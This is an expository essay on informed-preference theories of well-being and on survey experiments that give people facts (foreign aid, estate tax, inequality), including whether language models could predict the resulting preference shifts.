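# Information experiments as tests of predicted informed preferences

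## Informed preferences and experiments that give people facts

An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant true information. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what a person really values, depends on these preferences. Nobody has ever observed one, because nobody has all the relevant information on any substantial question. But social scientists can observe how people's preferences change when they learn one particular fact. In the United States, a common example is a fact about foreign aid.

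In a hypothetical poll, a voter says that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget and that the government should cut it. The pollster replies that the true share is about 1 percent and asks again whether to cut aid. The voter now thinks aid spending is about right.

Her mistake is common. KFF (2025), an American health-policy research organization, polled 1,322 adults in February 2025. On average, they guessed that aid took up 26 percent of the budget, and 58 percent of them thought the country was spending too much on it. After they heard the 1 percent figure, that proportion fell to 34 percent. Goldberg and Woodworth (2026), in *Budgetary Illusions*, found typical guesses of 20 to 25 percent in surveys spanning more than three decades. When surveys up to 2010 asked what share of the budget aid should get, the typical answer was about 10 percent. A voter who believes the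 share is 25 percent and wants it cut to 10 therefore wants a share roughly ten times the real one.

The mistake in this example may be smaller than it looks, since many people take "foreign aid" to include military spending overseas, as *Public Ignorance or Elitist Jargon* argues. The true share also depends on the date. KFF (2026) gives about 1 percent as the historical figure, but the Trump administration has frozen and cut aid since early 2025.

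### What a fully informed person would want

Most people would put more weight on the voter's second answer than on her first. Full-information theories extend that judgment to the answer she would give if she were fully informed.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person vividly and repeatedly brings to mind "all available relevant information" (quoted in Velleman 1988). For Brandt, the good is what a person would rationally desire. Peter Railton, in *Moral realism* (1986), identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational,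 which he took to require all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones and good deliberation.

An informed person may want something different for themselves than for their less informed self. A person who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but would want their actual, lost self to carry one. This difference matters less for foreign aid, because the voter is judging a policy rather than deciding what to do herself.

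None of these theories supplies correct answers to check predictions against. To find out what the voter would want with full information, someone would have to teach her what each aid program achieves, what else the money could buy, how other governments would react to a cut, what the recipients' lives are like, and much more. No human being could hold all of this in mind, so researchers can't check a prediction by interviewing a fully informed voter, the way a forecaster can check an election prediction against the count.

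The prediction also cannot be checked against a separate fact about the voter's good, because on the theories above, what her fully informed self would want is what makes something good for her (or gives her a reason). This rules out a common way of judging an instrument that people cannot check directly, which is to compare it with another measure of the same thing. Critics also doubt that full information would lead her to a single answer.

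Idealization is the imagined improvement of a person's information, reasoning or imagination that leads from her present preferences to her informed ones. For the part that concerns information, let $P(K)$ be the preference the voter has when she knows the facts in the set $K$. Today she knows $K_0$, and her preference, $P(K_0)$, is to cut the aid. If she learns the fact about the budget share, $f$, her preference is then $P(K_0 + f)$. This is a one-step idealization, the smallest kind, in which a person learns one fact or one short set of facts. If she also learns where the money goes ($g$) and how much of it buys medicines ($h$), her preference is $P(K_0 + f + g + h)$. This is a partial idealization, which goes only some of the way to the informed preference, $P(K^*)$, where $K^*$ contains everything relevant. Pollsters can observe $P(K_0)$ and $P(K_0 + f)$ and, with patience, $P(K_0 +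 f + g + h)$.

Economists would describe the voter's change of mind differently. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart 2021) sets out the standard theory, in which choices result from preferences, constraints and beliefs, and information changes beliefs and perceived constraints. On this account, the voter may have wanted the same thing all along, such as for most of her taxes to be spent at home, and only her belief about the budget has changed. Full-information theorists can accept this description because they are asking about her attitude to the cut itself, which did change.

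### How an experiment isolates the effect of a fact

KFF asked the same people the same question before and after telling them the figure. This design is cheap to run and the drop was large, but the design cannot show how much of the drop the fact caused. People who hear a correction and are immediately asked the same question again may guess that the pollster expects a new answer. In the surveys of this kind that Goldberg and Woodworth collected, the follow-up question is whether respondents would revise their view, which comes close to inviting them to do so.

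An information-provision experiment deals with part of this problem by giving the fact to a random subset of participants and comparing their later beliefs and preferences with those of the rest. Gilens (2001) used such randomized survey experiments in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* to study policy-specific facts such as the aid share. The method is useful when researchers can't vary the fact itself, such as the size of the aid budget, but can change what some participants believe about it.

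Researchers usually begin the experiment by asking participants what they already believe, preferably as a number. Suppose participants describe the immigrant share of the American population as "high" and then learn that it is 12 percent. Some had 5 percent in mind and others 30, and Haaland and colleagues point out that without a numerical answer, researchers can't tell whether each participant should revise up or down. They also recommend asking participants how confident they are, to separate people who firmly hold a false belief from people who have no idea. On political topics, some researchers pay for accurate answers because payment can shrink the gap between what Democrats and Republicans claim to believe, though it can lead participants to look up the answers online.

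Next, a computer randomly assigns each participant to the informed group or the control group. The informed group reads that foreign aid makes up about 1 percent of the budget. In the simplest design, the control group reads nothing. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, in party and education and in traits that nobody measured, such as distrust of official statistics. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the difference in treatment.

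The researchers then measure beliefs again. When the information is an official figure, this second measurement mostly shows whether participants noticed and trusted it. A voter who read the sentence and still thinks the share is 20 percent has not learned the fact, so her later answer about cutting aid is poor evidence of what she would want if she knew it. Asking the same question twice can puzzle members of the control group, who have heard nothing new in between, and can push people to stay consistent with their first answer. Some researchers therefore change the format of the second question or ask about a related quantity.

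Both groups then answer the same question about their preferences, such as whether the government spends too much on foreign aid, and the researchers compare the answers.

### The average treatment effect

The change in a stated preference that the information causes is the shift. For voter $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the answer she would give after reading the fact and $Y_i(0)$ the answer she would give at the same moment without it, with 1 standing for "too much" and 0 for anything else. Her individual shift is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. The average treatment effect is the mean of these shifts over all $N$ people in the group:

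$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

No one can compute this directly, because each participant either read the fact or did not, and the other answer stays unknown. Random assignment gets around the gap. The control group's mean stands in for what the informed group would have answered without the fact, so the estimate is a subtraction:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \bar{Y}_{\text{informed}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

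An invented experiment has 1,000 voters, 500 in each group. In the control group, 300 voters (60 percent) answer "too much", compared with 210 (42 percent) in the informed group. The estimated average treatment effect is 42 − 60 = −18 percentage points. Chance differences between groups of this size give the estimate a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the fact very probably lowered the share of voters who answer "too much".

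Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives the net change in opinion, but it doesn't show who changed their minds. The share who think spending is too high would be 42 percent if 18 percent of the voters gave up that view and nobody adopted it, but also if 30 percent gave it up and 12 percent adopted it.

One practical worry is that information can move people in opposite directions, so the average effect can be near zero even when many people have changed their minds. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment that told people their true position in the income distribution. Some participants had placed themselves too high and others too low, so some revised their beliefs down and others up. This is one reason to collect prior beliefs. Researchers can then estimate the effect separately for each group and check whether the people who were furthest off moved most. Each estimate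 is still an average, but over a smaller group.

### Asking a language model to predict the result

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so it can be used to guess how a survey respondent would answer. To simulate the foreign-aid experiment, a researcher writes a profile of, for example, a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who left education after high school, votes Republican and guesses that aid takes 25 percent of the budget. Below the profile, the researcher adds the text that the informed group read, followed by the survey question and its answer options. The model then produces an answer, or the researcher records the probability it assigns to each option. A second run uses the same profile and question but omits the informed group's text.

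Say the model gives a probability of 0.66 to "too much" in the run without the fact and 0.41 in the run with it. The predicted shift for this profile is −0.25. The researcher repeats the procedure for many profiles, chosen to resemble the people in the real sample, and averages the answers in each condition. The difference between the two simulated groups is the predicted average treatment effect:

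$$\widehat{\text{ATE}}_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[m_j(\text{fact}) - m_j(\text{no fact})\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's probability of "too much" for profile $j$. If the average is −25 points and the human experiment gave −18, the prediction is off by 7 points. A useful model must at least beat the no-change baseline, which predicts that the information has no effect and is off by 18 points in this case. One experiment is weak evidence, so a serious test compares predicted and measured effects over many facts and many policies.

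A researcher can run the model on the same profile with and without the fact, which gives a predicted shift for every profile. The human experiment doesn't measure individual shifts, so these individual predictions can't be checked against it. A model could therefore match the average of −18 closely and still be wrong about most of the people in that average.

The researcher can include ten facts in the prompt instead of one, or add the model's answer after the first fact to the profile for the second, and repeat this for any number of rounds. This is simulated idealization, a model's step-by-step prediction of what a person would prefer after learning or reflecting more. The researcher can also skip the steps and ask what the woman in Ohio would want if she knew everything relevant. The model will answer in the same confident prose, because it can produce a likely continuation of the text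 even if no such person has ever existed.

Suppose that a model has predicted the measured shifts well in hundreds of experiments. Its record covers a tested range, meaning the topics, people, kinds of information and number of steps for which someone has compared its predictions with real people's responses. A reader then gives the model a long description of their own life and opinions and asks what they would want with full information. The answer concerns a single person and far more facts than any experiment has given anyone. To trust it on the basis of the model's record, the reader needs some reason to think that whatever makes the predictions accurate inside the tested range continues to work outside it.

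## Why one true fact can lead away from the informed preference

Learning something true can move a person's preference away from the one she would have if she knew everything relevant. Suppose a woman rates her support for a public health program at 50 out of 100, and only three facts she doesn't yet know would matter to her. Learning what the program costs would lower her support by 15 points. Learning how much it improves people's health would raise it by 25, and learning that it saves the government money in later years would raise it by 10. Her informed preference is therefore:

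$$P(K^*) = 50 - 15 + 25 + 10 = 70$$

Suppose a respondent's answer is 50 and her informed preference is 70. If a researcher tells her only the costs, her answer falls to 35, and the gap grows from 20 points to 35. She knows more than she did and has picked up no false belief, but her new answer is a worse guide to her informed preference than her old one was.

| Facts she has learned | Support | Distance from 70 |
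|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| Costs | 35 | 35 |
| Health gains | 75 | 5 |
| Savings | 60 | 10 |
| Costs and health gains | 60 | 10 |
| Costs and savings | 45 | 25 |
| Health gains and savings | 85 | 15 |
| All three | 70 | 0 |

Even learning two of the three facts can leave her farther from 70 than learning none, as happens with the costs and the savings. If she already knows about the health gains, learning about the savings triples her distance from 70.

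Let $G$ be the gap between her informed preference and her present one, and let $d$ be the shift that a fact causes. After she learns the fact, the gap is $G - d$. The gap grows if $d$ points the opposite way from $G$, or if it points the same way but is more than twice as large. If $G$ is 20, for example, a fact moves her farther from her informed preference if it lowers her support or raises it by more than 40.

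Suppose a language model correctly predicts that she will move to 35 when she hears the costs. This doesn't show that it can predict her informed preference. If the health gains would instead raise her support by only 5 points and there were no savings, her informed preference would be 40, and the news about costs would bring her closer to it. The experiment would still give the same result, and the model would get the same perfect score. The two cases differ only in facts that nobody told her, so no measurement of her response to the costs can distinguish them.

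### How often a true fact leads the wrong way

Facts still help on average, under some assumptions. Suppose that $n$ unknown facts matter, that their effects add up, and that each effect comes independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, so any fact is as likely to raise her support as to lower it. The probability that the first fact takes her farther from her informed preference is then:

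$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The chance that a single fact moves a person further from her informed preference is 39 percent when there are three facts to learn, 45 percent when there are ten and 48 percent when there are a hundred. The expected squared distance still falls by a fraction $1/n$, which is a third with three facts and 1 percent with a hundred. So when there is a great deal to learn, a single fact is only slightly more likely than not to bring her closer.

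The bell curve centered on zero describes someone whose present preference is her best guess at her informed one. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) proposes a similar principle for beliefs, called Ideal Reflection, under which a person's beliefs should match what she expects an ideal version of herself to believe. But many people's preferences would shift in a predictable direction if they were better informed. Voters who overestimate foreign aid, for example, share the same error, so a pollster can guess which way correcting it will move their preferences.

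The assumption also fails when someone selects the facts. An opponent of the health program could tell the woman only about its costs, in more and more detail, without saying anything false.

### Facts that matter only together

If effects always added up, researchers could run one experiment on each fact and sum the results. In the example, the three experiments would find effects of −15, +25 and +10, and adding them would give an estimate of 70 for informed support, even though no participant had learned all three facts.

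But the effect of learning two facts isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the program's clinics screen everyone for a kidney disease that doctors can cure if they find it early. The woman assumes that the disease is incurable and that the program doesn't screen for it. If she hears only about the screening, her support stays at 50, because she sees no use in finding a disease that nobody can cure. If she hears only about the cure, her support also stays at 50, because she still thinks the program doesn't look for the disease. If she hears both, her support rises to 70.

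The interaction between facts $a$ and $b$ is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

$$P(K_0 + a + b) - P(K_0 + a) - P(K_0 + b) + P(K_0) = 70 - 50 - 50 + 50 = 20$$

If two experiments each gave people one of the facts, both would find no effect. The no-change baseline would be exactly right in both, and adding the two results would miss the 20-point effect of giving people both facts together.

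Summing the separate effects can also overstate the joint effect. Two reports of the same health gains might each raise support by 20 points when read alone, but the second adds nothing for someone who has read the first. The sum is then 40 points, though the true joint effect is 20.

Measuring every interaction is impractical with more than a handful of facts. Ten facts make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, including no facts at all. Researchers can skip most of these by giving participants all ten facts at once, but they can't give participants every relevant fact. A model that predicts the effects of single facts very well may still predict their combined effect badly, and only tests that vary the number of facts would reveal this.

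### When the order of learning changes the result

So far her preference has depended only on which facts she knows, not on the order in which she learned them. On one route through the table she passes through 35 and 45, on another through 75 and 85, and she ends at 70 either way. But suppose that hearing the costs first puts her off the program, so that she discounts the evidence on health and it raises her support by 10 points instead of 25. She then ends at 55, though she would have ended at 70 if she had heard the health evidence first. Because of this path dependence, there are two answers to the question of what she would want if she knew all the facts.

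Some order effects come from limits of attention and memory. *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty* (Bohren, Hascher and colleagues, 2024) compares people who see all the possible outcomes of an option, such as a stock, at once with people who see them one at a time. The paper argues that limited attention makes the first group overweight unlikely but striking outcomes, while imperfect recall distorts what the second group learns. A full-information theorist can set these effects aside because the theory already imagines a person without such limits.

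*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a harmless case. Someone who wants to find their favorite ice cream can cleanse their palate between flavors and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavor comes first. These steps keep the order of tasting from distorting the answer.

Other order effects occur because an experience changes the person who is learning. Sobel recalls in the later article that *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) used the example of a first kiss. A person can't find out what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after one of them none of the others would be a first kiss. Nothing like a palate cleanser can restore her inexperience.

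In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) sees the same contingency in how people ordinarily acquire their values. For example, someone might fall for a partner who loves the Stoics, follow her to another state, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. Even if an idealized person eventually read every book and had every experience, the first ones might shape that person's response to the rest.

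How vividly she learns something may matter too. The woman judging the program could read that it prevents a thousand cases of kidney failure, or spend a day on a dialysis ward. Brandt's test requires vividness, and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like. If she visits the ward but only reads the tax figures, the difference in vividness favors the program. To judge fairly, she would need an equally vivid grasp of the taxpayers' side. When the choice is between whole lives, an equally vivid grasp of each seems to require living them.

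### Whether one person could take it all in

Sobel (1994) considers an adviser who does live all the lives. The pseudonymous writer gwern separates two versions in *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong. In the serial version, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them. By the fortieth life, she knows too much to experience it as someone with only that life would. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next. This keeps the experience authentic, but her judgments at different times may conflict, and the theory then needs a way to combine them into a single verdict.

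Sobel also gives a reason to expect problems with any such adviser. In a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, he writes that the limitations the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, or one in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person picks, she will become someone who values some of what it contains. Norlin's (1995) review illustrates the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character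 on which to base a preference.

Rosati's second objection applies even if such an adviser is possible. Loeb (1995) notes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that part of the appeal of full-information theories is that a person's good depends on something in her own motivations, which helps explain why she should take an interest in it. But an adviser who understands how blunt criticism hurts people's friends must be able to empathize with those friends. In Norlin's account of the argument, a person without that empathy may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as a chocolate-hater is by the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-loving self.

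Choosing between policies is less demanding for the adviser than choosing between lives. But a voter would still have to adopt several unfamiliar points of view to understand what the health program means to its patients, its nurses and the people who pay for it.

### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

Railton's theory already contains part of an answer, because the informed self only advises the actual self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. A sensible adviser would not urge the laborer to acquire that taste.

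Shemmer argues that the adviser needs some standard for adjusting her own desires to the laborer's situation. The obvious standard, wishing the laborer well, would make the theory circular, because wishing someone well means wanting what is good for him, which is what the theory set out to define. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who, once informed, converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. He argues that one reading of Railton's theory gives a coherent and determinate answer and escapes Sobel's and Rosati's objection, but he thinks this reading clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

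Defenders can also require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept a theory that requires all the person is capable of knowing. Some prominent accounts already require less. On Sobel's reading, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

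This is probably the best reply for anyone who wants to connect the theory to experiments, because it sets a target that a person could reach. But it doesn't justify inferences from single facts. The woman could easily understand all three facts about the health program, and learning the first still moved her preference in the wrong direction.

A third group of replies allows some imprecision. gwern's reconstruction describes several of them. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they rank ice creams. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, denies that the adviser must live a life to judge it. Beaulieu (1997) argues against Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about who to become are part of her present motivations,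 so the theory can take them into account.

A commenter on gwern's post would have the theory give no answer where the informed selves disagree. On this view, if some of them recommend one life and others another, the two lives are not comparable, much as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Applied to the health program, this would make the informed preference a range from 55 to 70. Even with that range, the woman's present 50 is too low, and the 35 she reaches after hearing the costs is much too low.

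### Several idealizations may be equally eligible

Carlsmith raises a problem that would remain even if every adviser were possible. If a robot's goal were written in a particular part of its program, engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human beings, he assumes, have no such place in them, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles. Full-information theories rely on the idealization to turn this tangle into a definite set of values, so nobody can pick the right idealization by checking which one leaves the person's values unchanged.

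He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that she too would become an egoist if she read it, and that she would then think the book had opened her eyes. For now, she calls it brainwashing. On a full-information theory, there is no independent truth about value that could settle whether her idealized self should read it.

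Carlsmith considers several ways to single out one idealization and finds problems with each. Full information is the most natural candidate, but two fully informed versions of a person may differ because they learned things in a different order. And if facts alone don't settle how she should weigh fairness against loyalty now, more facts won't either. She could choose by her present opinions about how to reflect, but she may be torn about those too, or may come to think them mistaken. Letting her idealized self choose would be circular, because a process that brainwashed her could also leave her convinced that it was the right one.

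Sobel's later article, written in reply to a different critic, David Enoch, offers a partial answer. Enoch had argued that people have a reason to repair a watch only because the time doesn't depend on the watch. He saw no similar reason to improve desires if desires make things good. Sobel replies that the improvement gives the person an accurate picture of the option. If she pictures the option wrongly, her desire is, in a sense, not for the option as it really is.

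This gives a principled way to choose among many idealizations, because it rules out blows to the head and propaganda, which don't improve anyone's understanding of their options. But it doesn't settle the case of the novel, which may improve the reader's understanding of the world and also change her.

The other response is to hope that the eligible idealizations mostly agree. Carlsmith allows that they may, and thinks some conclusions are safe even if they don't. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him. Where the versions disagree, he thinks a person ultimately has to decide for herself which to listen to. If he is right, using a model to predict a single informed preference makes that decision for her without disclosing it.

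### Gaps that facts can close and gaps that they cannot

In the program example, lack of knowledge accounted for all 20 points of the woman's gap. Real gaps have other sources too. Shemmer shows several by building up the full-information theory in stages. A person who wants a strong drug because she has never heard of its long-term effects lacks information. But she could also hear about the effects and not understand them, or her desires might not fit together rationally. And to choose between two films, she needs to know how each would affect her, which descriptions of the films don't supply.

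In *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, the economist Abhishek Nagaraj (2025) discusses a similar division using the example of buying a car. A buyer who enters the wrong fuel efficiency makes a valuation error, and the correct number fixes it. A buyer who has all the right numbers but still falls for a flashy car that doesn't suit his family makes a choice error, and he needs to think harder about what he wants. Nagaraj adds that years of living with a choice can overturn a judgment that seemed settled on reflection.

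Imagination and experience are harder to supply than facts. Sobel describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Reading about pineapple might not create the desire. The woman judging the health program could likewise know exactly how many people it spares from dialysis but have no idea what dialysis is like. Even after finding out, she might be torn between helping the patients and lowering taxes, with nothing left to learn that would settle it.

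An information experiment changes only what participants have read, so comparing its two groups doesn't show how either would answer with better reasoning, a more vivid imagination or more experience.

Failures of reasoning also affect the shift that the experiment measures. Suppose the woman is told that the program costs 2 billion dollars a year. She thinks this is enormous, and her support drops 15 points. Divided among 330 million residents, the cost is about 6 dollars each, and if she had worked that out, her support might have dropped only 3 points. A model that predicts the 15-point drop is right about her actual response but wrong about her informed preference, which under the theory also requires better reasoning. The researcher can fix this by printing the cost per person, so that she doesn't have to work it out. It is much harder to see what the researcher could print to convey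 what a day on a dialysis ward is like.

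## What changed when people were given facts

Giving people a true and relevant fact usually changes their beliefs, but it often changes their policy preferences much less. A baseline that predicts no change does well when preferences hardly move, so a useful model would have to identify in advance the few facts that change them a great deal.

### Welfare, social mobility and immigration

Some of the early research was about welfare. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) distinguish people who don't know the facts from people who are misinformed, who confidently hold wrong beliefs. A survey of Illinois citizens, summarized in *Just the Facts, Ma'am*, found that many were misinformed, and their errors apparently affected their attitudes. Kuklinski and colleagues argue that widespread misinformation can make the public's preferences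 very different from those it would have if correctly informed. Misinformation also makes people harder to teach.

Experiments that gave people the correct facts had mixed results. Gilens found that policy-specific facts could change opinions. But *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment in which Kuklinski's group corrected people's badly mistaken beliefs about who receives welfare and how much of the federal budget it takes. The corrections had no effect on their preferences.

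Kuziemko and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013), who showed people their true place in the income distribution. Most of the poor participants had thought they ranked higher than they did. Once they learned their real position, they became more supportive of policies that target poverty.

In a study by Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018), which Haaland and colleagues discuss in their review, information made participants more pessimistic about social mobility. Their estimate of the chance that someone stays in the poorest fifth of the income distribution rose by 9.7 percentage points, but their average policy preferences hardly changed.

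In another experiment in the review, beliefs and preferences moved almost equally. Haaland and Roth (2020) gave participants research evidence that low-skilled immigration does not harm the labor market. Participants' optimism about its effects rose by 17.1 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), and their support for low-skilled immigration rose by 14.1 percent. This evidence directly addressed a common objection to the policy, whereas news about social mobility doesn't show which policy, if any, would improve it.

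### Inequality and the estate tax

Kuziemko and colleagues tested many policies at once between January 2011 and August 2012. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 3,741 people finished the survey. Respondents were younger, better educated and more liberal than the public, but reweighting the sample to resemble a national poll did not appreciably change the results.

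About half of the participants went through an interactive presentation. They typed in their household income and learned what share of households earned more. Then they saw what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had raised all incomes evenly. A graph showed that the economy had grown more slowly in periods when top tax rates were low. Finally, they learned that only the largest 0.1 percent of estates paid the estate tax, a tax on the property people leave when they die. The control group went straight to the questions.

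The table gives the main results. Its last column compares each effect with the gap between self-described liberals and conservatives in the control group.

| Question | Control group | Effect of the information | Effect as share of liberal–conservative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points | 54% |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points | 37% |
| Raise taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points | 11% |
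| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1 percent | 30% | +0.9 points | 9% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points | 10% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points | 204% |

The presentation made people noticeably more worried about inequality. It moved their views on taxes and the minimum wage only about a tenth of the distance between conservatives and liberals. It had no significant effect on support for food stamps or the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. Support for raising the estate tax, however, tripled, an effect twice as large as the gap between liberals and conservatives.

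Twenty percent of the informed group dropped out, compared with 9 percent of the control group. This would distort the comparison if, for example, the presentation had led more conservatives to leave. But the people who finished were similar in both groups, and the main effects kept the same direction even when Kuziemko and colleagues assumed that every dropout would have answered like a typical liberal, or that every dropout would have answered like a typical conservative.

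The choice of facts is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in informed preferences. Kuziemko and colleagues wanted to know whether any information could move support for redistribution, so they picked facts they thought would. The graph shows a raw correlation between tax rates and growth. The figure for what people would have earned ignores the possibility that making incomes more equal might slow growth. Participants who had also read the best case against high taxes might have answered differently, so the shifts are weak evidence of what they would want after hearing both sides.

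### What the estate tax fact did

Many Americans were wrong about who pays the estate tax. Kuziemko and colleagues cite survey figures from Slemrod (2006) in which 82 percent of respondents favored repealing the tax and 49 percent thought most families had to pay it. The public knew more about other policies. In a Pew poll, 73 percent could identify the current minimum wage. In a pilot survey, participants guessed that people in the top tax bracket paid 29 percent of their income on average, and the true figure was 26 percent.

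To find out how much of the large effect came from the fact itself, Kuziemko and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,777 people. One group saw only the original estate tax slide, which had a picture of a mansion and the argument that the tax helps "level the playing field". Another group read four dry sentences about who pays. The survey also asked people to choose from seven answers for the share of people who die who are subject to the tax. In the control group, 12 percent chose the right answer, fewer than expected from random guessing.

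| Version | Rise in correct answers | Rise in support for a higher estate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Four dry sentences | 37.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Mansion and argument | 31.6 points | 28.9 points |

The dry version taught the fact slightly better but raised support by little more than a third as much. The 18-point difference must come from the picture, the argument or both. If the argument gave participants a good reason they hadn't considered, its effect counts as a step toward their informed preference, but an effect that came from resentment of people with mansions probably doesn't.

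Dividing the rise in support by the rise in correct answers gives a rough estimate of how much the fact matters to the people who learn it:

$$\frac{10.9}{37.5} \approx 0.29$$

If the four sentences worked only by teaching this fact, about 29 of every 100 people who learned it came to favor a higher tax. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, and Haaland and colleagues warn that such estimates fail when the information changes several beliefs at once. The same division for the mansion version gives 0.91. It is hard to believe that learning who pays would change nine in ten people's minds, so that slide very likely worked in other ways too. Even 0.29 may be too high, because someone who had believed that 60 percent of people pay and now chose 1 percent was still counted as wrong.

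Another study found an effect in the same direction. Kuziemko and colleagues cite Sides (2011), who found that telling people how few pay the estate tax sharply reduced support for its repeal.

The information changed opinions more than willingness to act. After the original presentation, the share who supported a higher estate tax rose by 36 points, while the share who said they would petition their senator for one rose by 6. The change in opinion also partly faded. Among 145 people from one round of the survey who answered again a month later, the effect had fallen from 34 points to 20. The paper's introduction describes the effect as "virtually unchanged", which understates the decline, although the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

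### Why other preferences moved so little

A simple formula helps to sort out the possible reasons. Let $\Delta B_k$ be the change that the information causes in belief $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight that this belief carries in a preference. Then the shift is roughly:

$$\Delta P \approx \sum_k w_k \,\Delta B_k$$

The shift in preference can be small because the information barely changed the belief, because the belief has little effect on the preference, or because another belief also changed and had the opposite effect.

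Most participants in the inequality experiment understood the information, with 74 percent getting at least five of six comprehension questions right, so inattention or misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small shifts. But they learned less from it than participants learned from the estate tax figure. Three quarters of the control group already thought that inequality had increased, and the presentation raised that proportion by only 12 points. If changing this belief affected preferences as much as learning the estate tax fact did, it would produce a shift of about 0.29 × 12 = 3.5 points. The measured effects were 5 points for taxes on millionaires and 3 for the minimum wage. The comparison is rough, because the presentation changed several beliefs and included some advocacy. Still, it suggests that people's preferences may be about as sensitive to facts in these cases as in the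 case of the estate tax, and that the shifts were smaller mostly because participants had less left to learn.

People in the welfare experiment had a lot to learn, but their preferences didn't change. That result fits better with the second possibility, that the belief has little influence on their preferences. A voter can know what share of the budget goes to welfare without knowing whether the money helps anyone. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that the word "welfare" brings to mind racial stereotypes that the figures don't change.

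Kuziemko and colleagues tested the relevance of the information more directly with two further experiments. In the first, participants worked out the minimum monthly budget for a family like their own and compared it with the poverty line. Three quarters arrived at a budget above the line. The share who called poverty a very serious problem rose by 9 points, but support for antipoverty programs barely changed. In the second, participants did much the same exercise and then learned what a full-time minimum-wage job pays and that food stamps provide $150 a month per person. Support rose for the minimum wage, food stamps and public housing, although concern about poverty did not rise significantly. The increases for food stamps and public housing were only about 10 to 15 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

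The participants' concern about poverty and their support for policies could each rise without much change in the other. A fact about what a program does bears more directly on the choice to support it than a fact about how bad the problem is. A researcher who wants to predict shifts in support should look first at how directly a fact bears on that choice.

Distrust of government is another possible reason. The inequality presentation lowered the share of people who trusted the government from about 16 percent to 13. Perhaps participants blamed politicians for the problem and doubted that they would fix it. To see whether distrust affects policy preferences, Kuziemko and colleagues recruited 899 people and asked some of them questions designed to remind them of things they disliked about government, such as politicians who enrich themselves. Compared with people who weren't asked, their trust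 was 6 points lower, and their support for aid to the poor, food stamps and public housing was lower by 12 to 13 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Support for the minimum wage, which employers pay, did not change.

This shows that distrust can reduce support for government programs, but it probably explains only a little of the missing effect. The inequality presentation lowered trust by about half as much as the questions about government did. If support falls in proportion to trust, the distrust caused by the presentation would have offset an increase in support equal to about 6 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives, so the shifts would have been small even without it.

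However, trust in government was very low even before the presentation, and people who don't trust government may see no reason to support its programs, even if inequality concerns them. The experiment didn't test this, which would require raising some participants' trust and then checking whether the same facts about inequality had a larger effect on them.

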